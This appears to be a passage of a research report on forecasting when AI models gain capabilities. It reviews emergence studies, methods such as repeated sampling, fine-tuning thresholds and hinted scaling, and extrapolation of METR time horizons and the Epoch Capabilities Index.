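In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, failures and successes. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have created them.

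This kind of luck is hard to see because a company normally can't afford to train its largest model many times. Suppose a skill has a 30% chance of appearing at one size and an 80% chance at the next. An observer with a single run at each size would see failure followed by success 56% of the time, and would probably conclude that the skill needs the larger size, even though 30% of models at the smaller size would learn it. The evidence for this effect comes from small models and simple tasks, and training a frontier model from hundreds of seeds would be too expensive, so it remains an open question whether the skills that matter in frontier models behave this way.

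Training data can also produce thresholds. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the share of biographies was below a critical level, models memorised almost none of them, even if each fact appeared thousands of times in training. Companies seldom disclose their data mixtures, so an outsider is unlikely to know whether the next model will be above or below such a threshold.

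### Gains that the pretraining curve leaves out

Later training, tools and extra computation during use all improve scores without changing pretraining loss. Some of these additions help only above a certain scale. Wei and colleagues report that prompting a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and helped only when the models had been trained with around 10²³ operations. A developer who tried either technique on small models would have had good reason to abandon it. The thresholds weren't fixed, though, as another group soon got similar instruction-following from smaller models of a different design.

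Pretraining compute still limits what later training can achieve on some tests. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 models and training checkpoints, dating from 2022 to 2026, to estimate the best score developers could typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, a limit fitted to earlier models also described later ones well. In mathematics the limit kept rising, so newer models did better than older ones with the same pretraining compute. A forecaster who treated the older limit as a ceiling would have underestimated later mathematics scores by a growing margin.

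A model can score higher without further training if it uses more computing power to answer. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at two computing settings. At the higher setting, the model's score on a graduate-level science test rose by 7.8 percentage points relative to what its coding score would have suggested. The comparison illustrates the effect, but because it covers only one model, it is weak evidence of the effect's usual size.

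Giving a model tools can improve its capabilities even more abruptly. A model that fails at multiplying ten-digit numbers will usually succeed once it can run code. Forecasters could not have used the loss curve to predict when this would happen, however carefully they fitted it.

### Were the jumps a mirage?

For several years researchers argued over whether emergent abilities were real. Wei and colleagues had anticipated the main objection, that a score with no partial credit might hide gradual improvement. They considered this explanation incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require the model to get a long string exactly right.

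Schaeffer and colleagues took the objection much further in a 2023 paper. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods: all-or-nothing multiple choice and an exact match with the expected answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, the improvement looked smooth. They also deliberately produced jumps in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

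An article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", the paper it covered, argues only that some of the reported cases were artefacts, and explicitly does not claim that large models cannot have emergent abilities.

Berti and colleagues doubt some of that. Counting wrong tokens may be a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that one of the paper's demonstrations of smoothness uses a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks modest.

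The most direct reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same body of text. On MMLU, on a Chinese exam benchmark, and on English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems, models of every size performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exam benchmarks with smooth measures, including the probability given to the correct answer, and still found the turning point. One of these measures, the Brier score, did improve somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that this needn't mean progress on the task. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so it can't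 be compared with the losses OpenAI has published.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly superseded that exchange by making the choice between "real" and "mirage" look too simple. Zhao and colleagues' results support parts of both positions, since an individual model may gain a skill abruptly while the chance of gaining it rises smoothly. Gu and colleagues found thresholds that also appeared in loss, which is a smooth measure.

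Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, analysed more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard on twelve benchmarks and found gradual curves, some of them wavy, with no sharp transitions. This result is still compatible with sudden jumps in individual models, because models with different designs and training data would gain a skill at different points, and averaging over them would blur the jumps. The average is less useful to a forecaster, who usually wants to know about one company's next model.

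Other critics, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), argue that no score curve, whatever its shape, can show whether an ability is emergent. In their view, calling an ability emergent requires finding a simpler mechanism inside the model that explains it. The attention patterns in Pythia are a small step toward finding such a mechanism. For forecasting, however, the definition matters less than whether anyone can predict the change.

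### Smooth afterwards, unpredictable before

Smooth progress on some measure does not show that a jump in capability was predictable, because researchers usually find that measure after the jump. BIG-Bench alone had 39 preferred metrics, so a researcher who already knows where the jump occurred has a good chance of finding one on which it disappears. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that with so many combinations of task, metric and model, some will look emergent by chance. A researcher searching for smooth progress could likewise find it by chance.

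Even after choosing the right measure in advance, the forecaster has to convert it into the score that matters. An excellent forecast might predict that the next model will get 93% of steps right, and be accurate to within three percentage points. On a 30-step task, though, a success rate of 90% per step gives a 4% success rate on the whole task, while 96% per step gives 29%. In general, a small proportional error in the step rate becomes roughly *n* times as large in the result of an *n*-step task. The forecaster also has to know how many steps the task really has.

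Wei and colleagues encountered this difficulty with six BIG-Bench tasks. Loss on the correct answers improved smoothly even among small models whose scores were near chance, but this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

Loss has the same limitation. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same capabilities, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. A developer can therefore use loss to compare two models, but the comparison may not hold if the data changes. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had the same loss but very different abilities after the kind of training text changed.

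Apparent successes at prediction deserve the same scrutiny. Wu and Lo note that earlier attempts to forecast scores on particular tasks usually fitted an S-shaped curve to data that included models already past the threshold. Forecasting is much easier once scores have started to rise.

A fairer test fits the curve only to weak models and checks it against a much stronger one. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, using a family of models and a set of school mathematics problems. The strongest model, trained with 10²³ operations, solved 25.9% of the problems. A standard curve fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations underpredicted that score by 13 percentage points, or about half. Adding models trained with up to 10²² operations, a tenth of the strongest model's computing power, reduced the error only to 12 points, because nearly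 all of those models still scored close to zero.

The researchers got within 3 points by a different method. They had a separate model, with the solutions in its prompt, help the weak models choose each token, which raised the weak models' scores above zero. By varying the amount of help, they could fit a curve and predict the strongest model's score with no help. The weak models therefore contained information about the strong one that the ordinary test had missed. This is the best argument for taking smooth measures seriously. It supports searching for better measurements before a jump, but it doesn't show that past jumps were foreseeable. Showing that would require a forecast recorded beforehand, on a measure already chosen, along with a record of the forecasts that failed.

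### What a score near zero tells a forecaster

Suppose a model fails all 100 attempts at the 30-step task. This result is virtually certain if the model gets 50% of steps right, and still 88% likely if it gets 80% right. A forecaster who thought these two success rates equally likely before the test should now put them at 53% and 47%, so the test barely helps distinguish them. Yet after three more halvings of the error rate at each step, a model that started at 50% would complete the task about 14% of the time, while one that started at 80% would complete it about 47% of the time.

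Developers have misjudged such scores too. GPT-3, given a single example, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with broadly the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times the computing power.

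The meaning of a low score also depends on the test. Guessing on a four-option test gives about 25%, so a model that scores near 0% is probably failing to answer in the required format. Zhao and colleagues reset and retrained the final layers of a small model, and in one cluster of runs it scored almost nothing on MMLU because it hadn't relearned how to give a valid answer. Refusals and weak elicitation can also lower a score, and a developer may be able to fix any of these problems quickly.

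A flat curve doesn't mean that a jump is close. In 2022, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models performed at chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, and forecasters couldn't tell from the scores which tasks would improve first. A forecaster who has only near-zero scores should therefore barely change their estimate of when the capability will appear. To narrow the range of dates, they need results that show how close the model came to succeeding, such as success rates on individual steps or scores when the model gets measured amounts of help.

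## Methods for predicting a capability before it appears

The obvious way to predict a capability is to plot test scores against training compute, fit an S-shaped curve and see where it rises. The usual choice is the sigmoid

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(x-m)}}$$

where *s* is the score, *x* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, *b* sets how steeply the score rises and *m* is the point at which it reaches 50%. The log odds of the score, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), equal *b*(*x* − *m*), which is a straight line, so two models are enough to find *b* and *m*.

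If a model trained with 10²² operations solves 1 problem on a 500-problem test and a model trained with 10²³ operations solves 3, their log odds are −6.21 and −5.11. So *b*, the increase in log odds per tenfold increase in compute, is 1.10, and *m* is 23 + 5.11/1.10, or about 27.6. This means a model is forecast to solve half the problems at 10<sup>27.6</sup> operations, roughly 40,000 times the larger model's compute. The forecast would be very different if either model had solved a few more or fewer problems.

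| Solved at 10²² | Solved at 10²³ | Compute at which the curve reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Just above 10²³ |
| 1 | 6 | 10<sup>25.4</sup> |
| 1 | 4 | 10<sup>26.5</sup> |
| 1 | 3 | 10<sup>27.6</sup> |
| 2 | 3 | 10<sup>35.5</sup> |
| 3 | 3 | Never |

If the true success rates were 0.2% and 0.6%, none of these results would be very surprising. The smaller model would score zero on 37% of such tests. The same calculation works well once scores are well above zero. If the models solved 50 and 125 problems, the curve would reach 50% at 10²⁴ operations, and one more correct answer from the smaller model would change the compute estimate by only about 5%.

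This happens with real models too. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the largest model, which actually scored 12%.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

With enough tries, a tester can measure success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled answers to each problem until one or two passed an automatic check, stopping at 100,000 tries. They took passes divided by tries as the success rate *P*, and fitted

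$$P = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters. This follows from the scaling law for loss if the loss on every token of the correct answer falls towards zero at the same rate.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used those with up to 1.5 billion to predict the scores of the largest. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, their best prediction was 5.987% and the actual score was 5.990%. The worst of their four main predictions, on a task of guessing films from emoji, was 0.31%, while the actual score was 0.26%. These results are impressive, but the largest model had only about 2.6 times the training compute of the next largest. It also still scored below 1% on two of the three tasks, so Hu and colleagues had accurately extended a very small trend but had not predicted a jump.

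Some forecasts span a larger gap in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports useful forecasts on one benchmark from models trained with as little as a hundredth of the target model's compute, with errors growing below that level. Accuracy also depends on the formula used to extrapolate. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a simple power law had an average relative error of 5% on HumanEval and 13% on LBPP, both coding benchmarks. A more flexible curve was less accurate on HumanEval but more accurate on LBPP.

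Repeated sampling doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements. It can also miss an acceleration. On five of eight tasks that required models to infer unusual patterns from examples, Hu and colleagues found success rates rising faster than their formula allows. They suggest that a model may contain two mechanisms for solving a task, and that the one that improves faster eventually overtakes the other. A curve fitted before that point would predict too low a score.

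Cost is the other obstacle. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack test costs $3,000 to $5,000. If a model succeeded once in a thousand attempts, seeing one success would cost $3 million to $5 million on average. Extrapolating from fewer attempts is cheaper but risky. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a common straight-line method often predicted impossible success rates above 100%. Adjusting the number of attempts for each problem and modelling how much the problems varied in difficulty gave much better estimates.

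Wu and Lo offer an alternative for multiple-choice tests, based on their finding that easy and hard questions can offset each other. They fit separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, average the two, and convert the result to accuracy. On MMLU, this method captured a rise that a sigmoid missed, even though the curves were fitted only to models below the threshold. But Wu and Lo chose the shapes of the curves after seeing the full pattern, and one is a fifth-degree polynomial, which is poorly constrained beyond the data.

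### Fine-tuning weaker models to find the threshold

Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on examples of a task. It can bring out an ability in a model that shows no sign of it when prompted. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, introduced a way to use this for forecasting:

1. Take copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, and note each copy's loss.
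2. Fine-tune every copy on several different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount, plot accuracy against loss. The line is flat for weak copies and bends upwards at some loss *E*. With more data, the bend occurs in weaker copies.
4. Fit a curve to how the bend moves, and extend it down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

The curve in the last step is

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

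where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *k*, *α* and *C* come from the fit. The result is a forecast of the loss at which a model will start to beat chance without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from the open OpenLLaMA family, then checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). They then removed the strongest copies to see how early the prediction would have worked. On MMLU, the first model past the threshold had 4.3 times as much training compute as the strongest model needed for the prediction. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 2.3 on a grammar test and 1.9 on a test of common sense. If a company quadrupled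 its training compute every year, these ratios would mean about six months' to a year's notice.

These predictions were mostly made from below the threshold, but three of the copies in the main GSM8K fit were already past it. Those copies scored under 3%, and nobody would have known they had passed the threshold without the larger models. Predictions that excluded them also succeeded, but one attempt failed between two successes, and Snell and colleagues used the earlier success to measure how far ahead they could predict.

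An error of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate test, the researchers used Meta's LLaMA 2 models to forecast when the family would start solving APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which even the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.16%. They put the threshold about 0.15 nats beyond that model, which they converted to 325 billion parameters, more than four times its size, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. They couldn't check the forecast because they had no larger model trained on the same data.

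It isn't clear why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced anyway, or it might reveal an ability the model already has. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective for agents, which must combine many skills, and that a threshold expressed as a loss value may not apply to models with a different design.

### Giving the model part of the answer

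In the forecast by van Adrichem and colleagues that came within 3 points, a stronger "teacher" model helped the weak models choose each token. The researchers also tested two simpler kinds of hint, which need only a worked solution to each problem. The model sees either the first part of the solution or the whole solution with some words hidden.

They then fitted a single formula to the scores at every level of help:

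$$s(x,h) = \max\bigl(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 x + \beta_2 h + \beta_3)\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the logarithm of compute or model size, *h* is the amount of help and σ(*z*) is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). *F* is the floor for weak models' scores, and *B* and *A* are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped part. Help and scale add together inside the curve, so each unit of help has the same effect as a fixed increase in *x* of *β*₂/*β*₁. Setting *h* to zero gives the forecast for a model working alone.

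The study covered Delphi, a family of models trained at 12 compute budgets for research on scaling, and four families of released models. The tests were GSM8K, AIME and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The median forecasting error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a sigmoid fitted to unaided scores. The average of the forecasts from the two simpler hints beat the sigmoid in 17 of 19 comparisons. In the Qwen2.5 case, the averaged forecast was off by 3 points and the sigmoid by 88.

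Some of this accuracy depended on errors that cancelled out. When the Delphi target had more than ten times the compute of the fitted models, the hidden-word forecasts were too low and the partial-solution forecasts were too high. Weak models also can't make much use of a written hint. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² operations solved at most 12% of the problems even with the full worked solution. The teacher method avoids this problem, but its accuracy was sensitive to chance differences between training runs. Its average error was 3.3 points when the researchers trained most of the small models three times, and 10.2 points when they used only the original runs.

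The teacher-assisted forecast for Delphi is the best evidence so far that someone could predict a jump from far below it. However, the strongest model already existed when the researchers made the forecast, and they chose their formula after seeing how scores behaved across whole model families. Their main results also leave out each family's scores on tests where all its models scored zero, which makes it hard to tell how often the method would predict a jump that never came.

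The need for worked solutions limits this method in practice. As models improve, people will find it harder to write problems that models can't solve and to provide a verified, readable solution for each. For a dangerous skill, the solution itself could be dangerous to share. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints for agents could be the first steps of a successful attempt, but they haven't tested this.

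### Predicting one score from several others

Outsiders often have little more than public benchmark scores to work with. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analyzed such scores for 77 open models on eight benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted averages of the scores that account for most of the variation between models. Three of these averages accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%, and the other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

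These three numbers are each model's positions on shared ability axes. To predict scores on a new test, Ruan and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the positions. Because the prediction uses these positions rather than compute, it works across model families that gain ability at different rates as compute grows, and for closed models whose training compute is secret.

In its main tests, "Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted a curve to 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, then tested it on 30 stronger ones. The curve predicted several supposedly emergent abilities much more accurately than compute alone did. On two collections of agent tasks, the paper also predicted GPT-4's scores accurately from those of much weaker models. Its formulas, published in May 2024, held up well that September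 when tested on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Ruan and colleagues published their predictions in advance, which makes this a fairer test than most. But they weren't predicting a capability before it appeared, because some of the models used for fitting already scored above chance. On two arithmetic tasks, so many of those models scored nearly perfectly that they cut the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value to make the test harder.

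The prediction also needs the stronger model's scores on the ordinary benchmarks, which a forecaster would have to predict first if the model doesn't exist yet. The method is therefore most useful for estimating results missing from published evaluations. For example, if a system card gives scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding but leaves out an agent test, an outsider can estimate that score. The estimate will be wrong if the company trained the model specifically for one of the tests, or if test questions leaked into its training data. Some of the original eight benchmarks were already too easy to separate large models in 2024, so a forecaster now would have to build the axes from harder ones.

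### The best score for a given amount of compute

Zhang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute, because average scores are a poor guide to what a determined developer could achieve. About 2% of models should score above the curve. They estimated that a developer with 10²⁴ operations of pretraining compute could reach about 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

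To check how quickly these boundaries go out of date, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and tested them on models from the next three months. They repeated this three times with models released up to March 2025. On the four benchmarks where the boundary held steady, the share of new models below it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the boundary rose greatly over the whole dataset, and more than the intended 2% of new models beat it in the earliest comparison. In a related analysis by model size, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from about 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on a broad test of knowledge.

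The boundary's stability is a modest result, because even a flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues also restricted these tests to amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so they tested whether the curve would hold over time, not whether it would predict the scores of larger models. Many of the models were well past the point where scores begin to rise, so the method can't show when an ability will first appear.

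The boundary is more useful as a warning. When new models repeatedly beat an old boundary, developers have found a better way to train them, and forecasts based on compute need to be raised. In mathematics, newer models beat the old boundary mainly at the high end of compute, where forecasters of frontier models most need it to hold.

### Watching for a precursor during training

Developers can also look inside a model during training for precursors of a capability. For example, small models abruptly learn to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Before a model learns to do this, one of its attention heads learns to attend to the previous token.

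In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether a precursor to a skill could predict when the skill would appear in a particular training run. The test used 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seed, with an alarm set for when the precursor passed a fixed strength. The skill appeared a median of 975 steps after the alarm, or about 15% of the training run. Runs with earlier alarms almost always gained the skill earlier (the rank correlation was 0.977). A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its alarm came a median of only 50 steps before the skill appeared.

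Howe calibrated a 300-step forecast window on half of the 30 runs, and the skill appeared within the window in all 15 of the others. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on different models. It was right for all ten runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive text, and for nine of ten runs trained on a different artificial language. The forecasts were modestly better than a simple guess. All 30 original runs gained the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so guessing the midpoint every time would have been wrong by at most 875 steps.

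To test for false alarms, Howe trained models that could never learn to copy, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The alarm did not go off in these models. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten runs that couldn't learn to copy. Requiring early signs of copying as well as the precursor removed these false alarms and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the runs that did learn.

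The timing rule also had to change, because halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the skill's appearance. Across 80 runs, Howe found that the skill appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm sounded. A window based on that ratio correctly predicted when the skill would appear in all five runs at a new learning rate.

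This is the most thorough test of false alarms among the methods here, but it covers one simple skill in tiny models. Most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor. Howe found the same order of events in three families of public models, but each configuration had only one training run, so Howe couldn't test whether the timing varied between runs. A company training a frontier model has the same problem, and it would also need to train comparison models that can't acquire the capability. Even if the method worked, a warning that came 15% of a three-month training run in advance would give about two weeks' notice, and only the company would receive it.

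### What access each method needs

An outsider can run several of these methods on released models, but forecasting a company's next model is harder. To plot the curves for repeated sampling and hints, an outsider needs several models from one family and a measure of their scale, and companies rarely disclose the compute or size of closed models. The fine-tuning method also requires comparable pretraining losses. Open families provide most of this information, so outsiders can test the methods on them. However, a threshold found in an open family may not apply to a closed one with different training data.

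| Method | Can an outsider run it on public models? | Does it need weights? | Does it need the developer's training runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Yes, with an automatic way to check answers | No | To forecast a closed family's next model, usually yes: smaller models and their scale |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, on open families with saved training copies | Yes, or a service that allows fine-tuning | Yes for a closed family: saved copies and their losses |
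| Written hints | Yes, with worked solutions | No | Usually, for the same reason as repeated sampling |
| Hints from a teacher model | Yes, on open models that divide text into the same tokens as the teacher | Yes, or full token probabilities | Yes for a long-range forecast: many small models, preferably trained more than once |
| Shared ability axes | Yes, from published scores | No | No, but it needs the new model's scores on other tests |
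| Upper-boundary curves | Yes, from published scores and compute estimates | No | No, but it needs the new model's pretraining compute |
| Internal precursors | Only after the fact, on saved copies of open models | Yes | Yes, while training is under way |

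## Extrapolating published capability measurements

Outsiders studying a closed company mostly have to work from published measurements of its successive released models. They mainly use METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and, since November 2026, OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. The simplest forecast plots these measurements against time and extends the line.

### How METR measures a time horizon

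METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled contractors to do the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)}}$$

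where *t* is the human time for a task, *P* is the agent's chance of success and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls each time the task gets twice as long. At *t* = *H* the chance is 50%, so *H* is the 50% time horizon. The curve crosses 80% at a shorter time, *H* × 2<sup>−1.39/*β*</sup>, which is the 80% time horizon.

A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives 14 hours and 1 hour for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the same curve, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about eight seconds, which is a good reason not to extrapolate the curve that far. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

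A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the agent's chance of success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors came to each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire and often much less for someone who knows the code.

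The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. Few of them are long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

Models now outgrow most benchmarks too quickly for any one of them to show a long trend. Epoch AI, a research group, gets round this by giving each model a single ability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then choosing the values that best reproduce the published results:

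$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the ability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b* and *a* is how sharply that benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but models released between them were evaluated on some of the same benchmarks as each, which puts them all on one scale. Todd counts 37 benchmarks in the index.

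The scale has no natural unit, so a forecaster can say that one model is 10 points ahead of another but not that it is 10% more capable. Anthropic computes its own version of the scale, probably with more internal benchmarks. o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o on that version.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration in it, but the multiple could be between four and ten depending on how they fit the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

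The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of slope. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, loss would take less than five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of the range in which Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, it would take nearly three years.

The record may also be unreliable. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI has little held-out data of this kind, that the figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Anthropic published its own curve in December, and its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies use different text, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the levels.

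The model with the lower loss isn't always the more capable one. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against about 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, 12 points below o3, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

This may be why METR sees no break in the Epoch index, or in an index of its own, matching the break in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers suggested in December that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, and that improving at this can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. Their hypothesis fits the Sonnet figures. A forecaster should treat loss as evidence about the base model and use the other two series to judge what the finished product can do.

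### From two measurements to a doubling time

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so their logarithm makes a roughly straight line against time. If the horizon goes from *H*₀ to *H*₁ over a period Δ*t*, the doubling time is

$$T = \frac{\Delta t}{\log_2(H_1/H_0)}$$

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, about 1 hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026. That is 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27) in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months.

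Their own estimate is 3.6 months. Part of the difference may come from the method, because a calculation from two points depends much more on each point than a line fitted to many models does. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 32 minutes gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, and starting from 106 minutes gives 5.1 months.

The comparison is also rough because the 1-hour figure comes from an older set of tasks and the 27-hour figure from newer, harder ones. In an earlier change, in January 2026, METR moved from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days (3.6 months) to 89 days (2.9 months), even though the trend was based on mostly the same models. Changing the tasks could therefore account for the whole gap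 between 4.2 months and 3.6.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a plausible systematic error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, the doubling time could change too, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether this had happened.

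Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time a task takes a person is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than those that take 30, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend that includes time horizons below 30 minutes may therefore make progress look faster than it was. The rise from 1 hour to 27 hours is above that range.

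### Giving a range

A forecaster should extend several trend lines, each with a reason behind it, because relying on one encourages overconfidence. Each trend in the table starts from 27 hours in November 2026, and the last column shows when it would reach the 500-hour threshold used as an example at the start of this report.

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon in November 2027 | Reaches 500 hours |
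|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | METR's 2024–2025 trend, newer tasks | 475 hours | November 2027 |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 estimate | 272 hours | February 2028 |
| 4.2 months | The two-point calculation | 196 hours | May 2028 |
| 7 months | METR's 2019–2025 trend | 89 hours | May 2029 |

The slowest row deserves some weight even though recent progress has been faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argued that companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, and that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of their computing power. Its best estimate was that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet, but companies may not have reached the limit the post describes.

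An error in the starting point shifts every forecast date in a row by the same amount. If the true horizon today were 2.3 times longer or shorter than the measured one, every date in the 3.6-month row would move by about four months. An error in the doubling time grows the further ahead the forecast goes. The fastest and slowest rows differ by a factor of 5 by November 2027, and would differ by a factor of nearly 30 a year later.

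Individual models also land above or below the trend line. The 3.6-month trend reaches about 350 hours at the end of 2027, so a model would need to reach only 1.4 times the trend value to pass 500. That wouldn't be surprising, given how imprecise the measurements are. It would therefore be a mistake to answer "no" with great confidence because the table gives "February 2028".

### Telling a steeper trend from a jump

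When a new model lands well above the line, progress may have become permanently faster, or it may have made a single leap and gone back to its old pace. A simple model allows for both:

$$y(t) = a + bt + c\,[t \ge t_0] + d\,\max(0,\, t - t_0)$$

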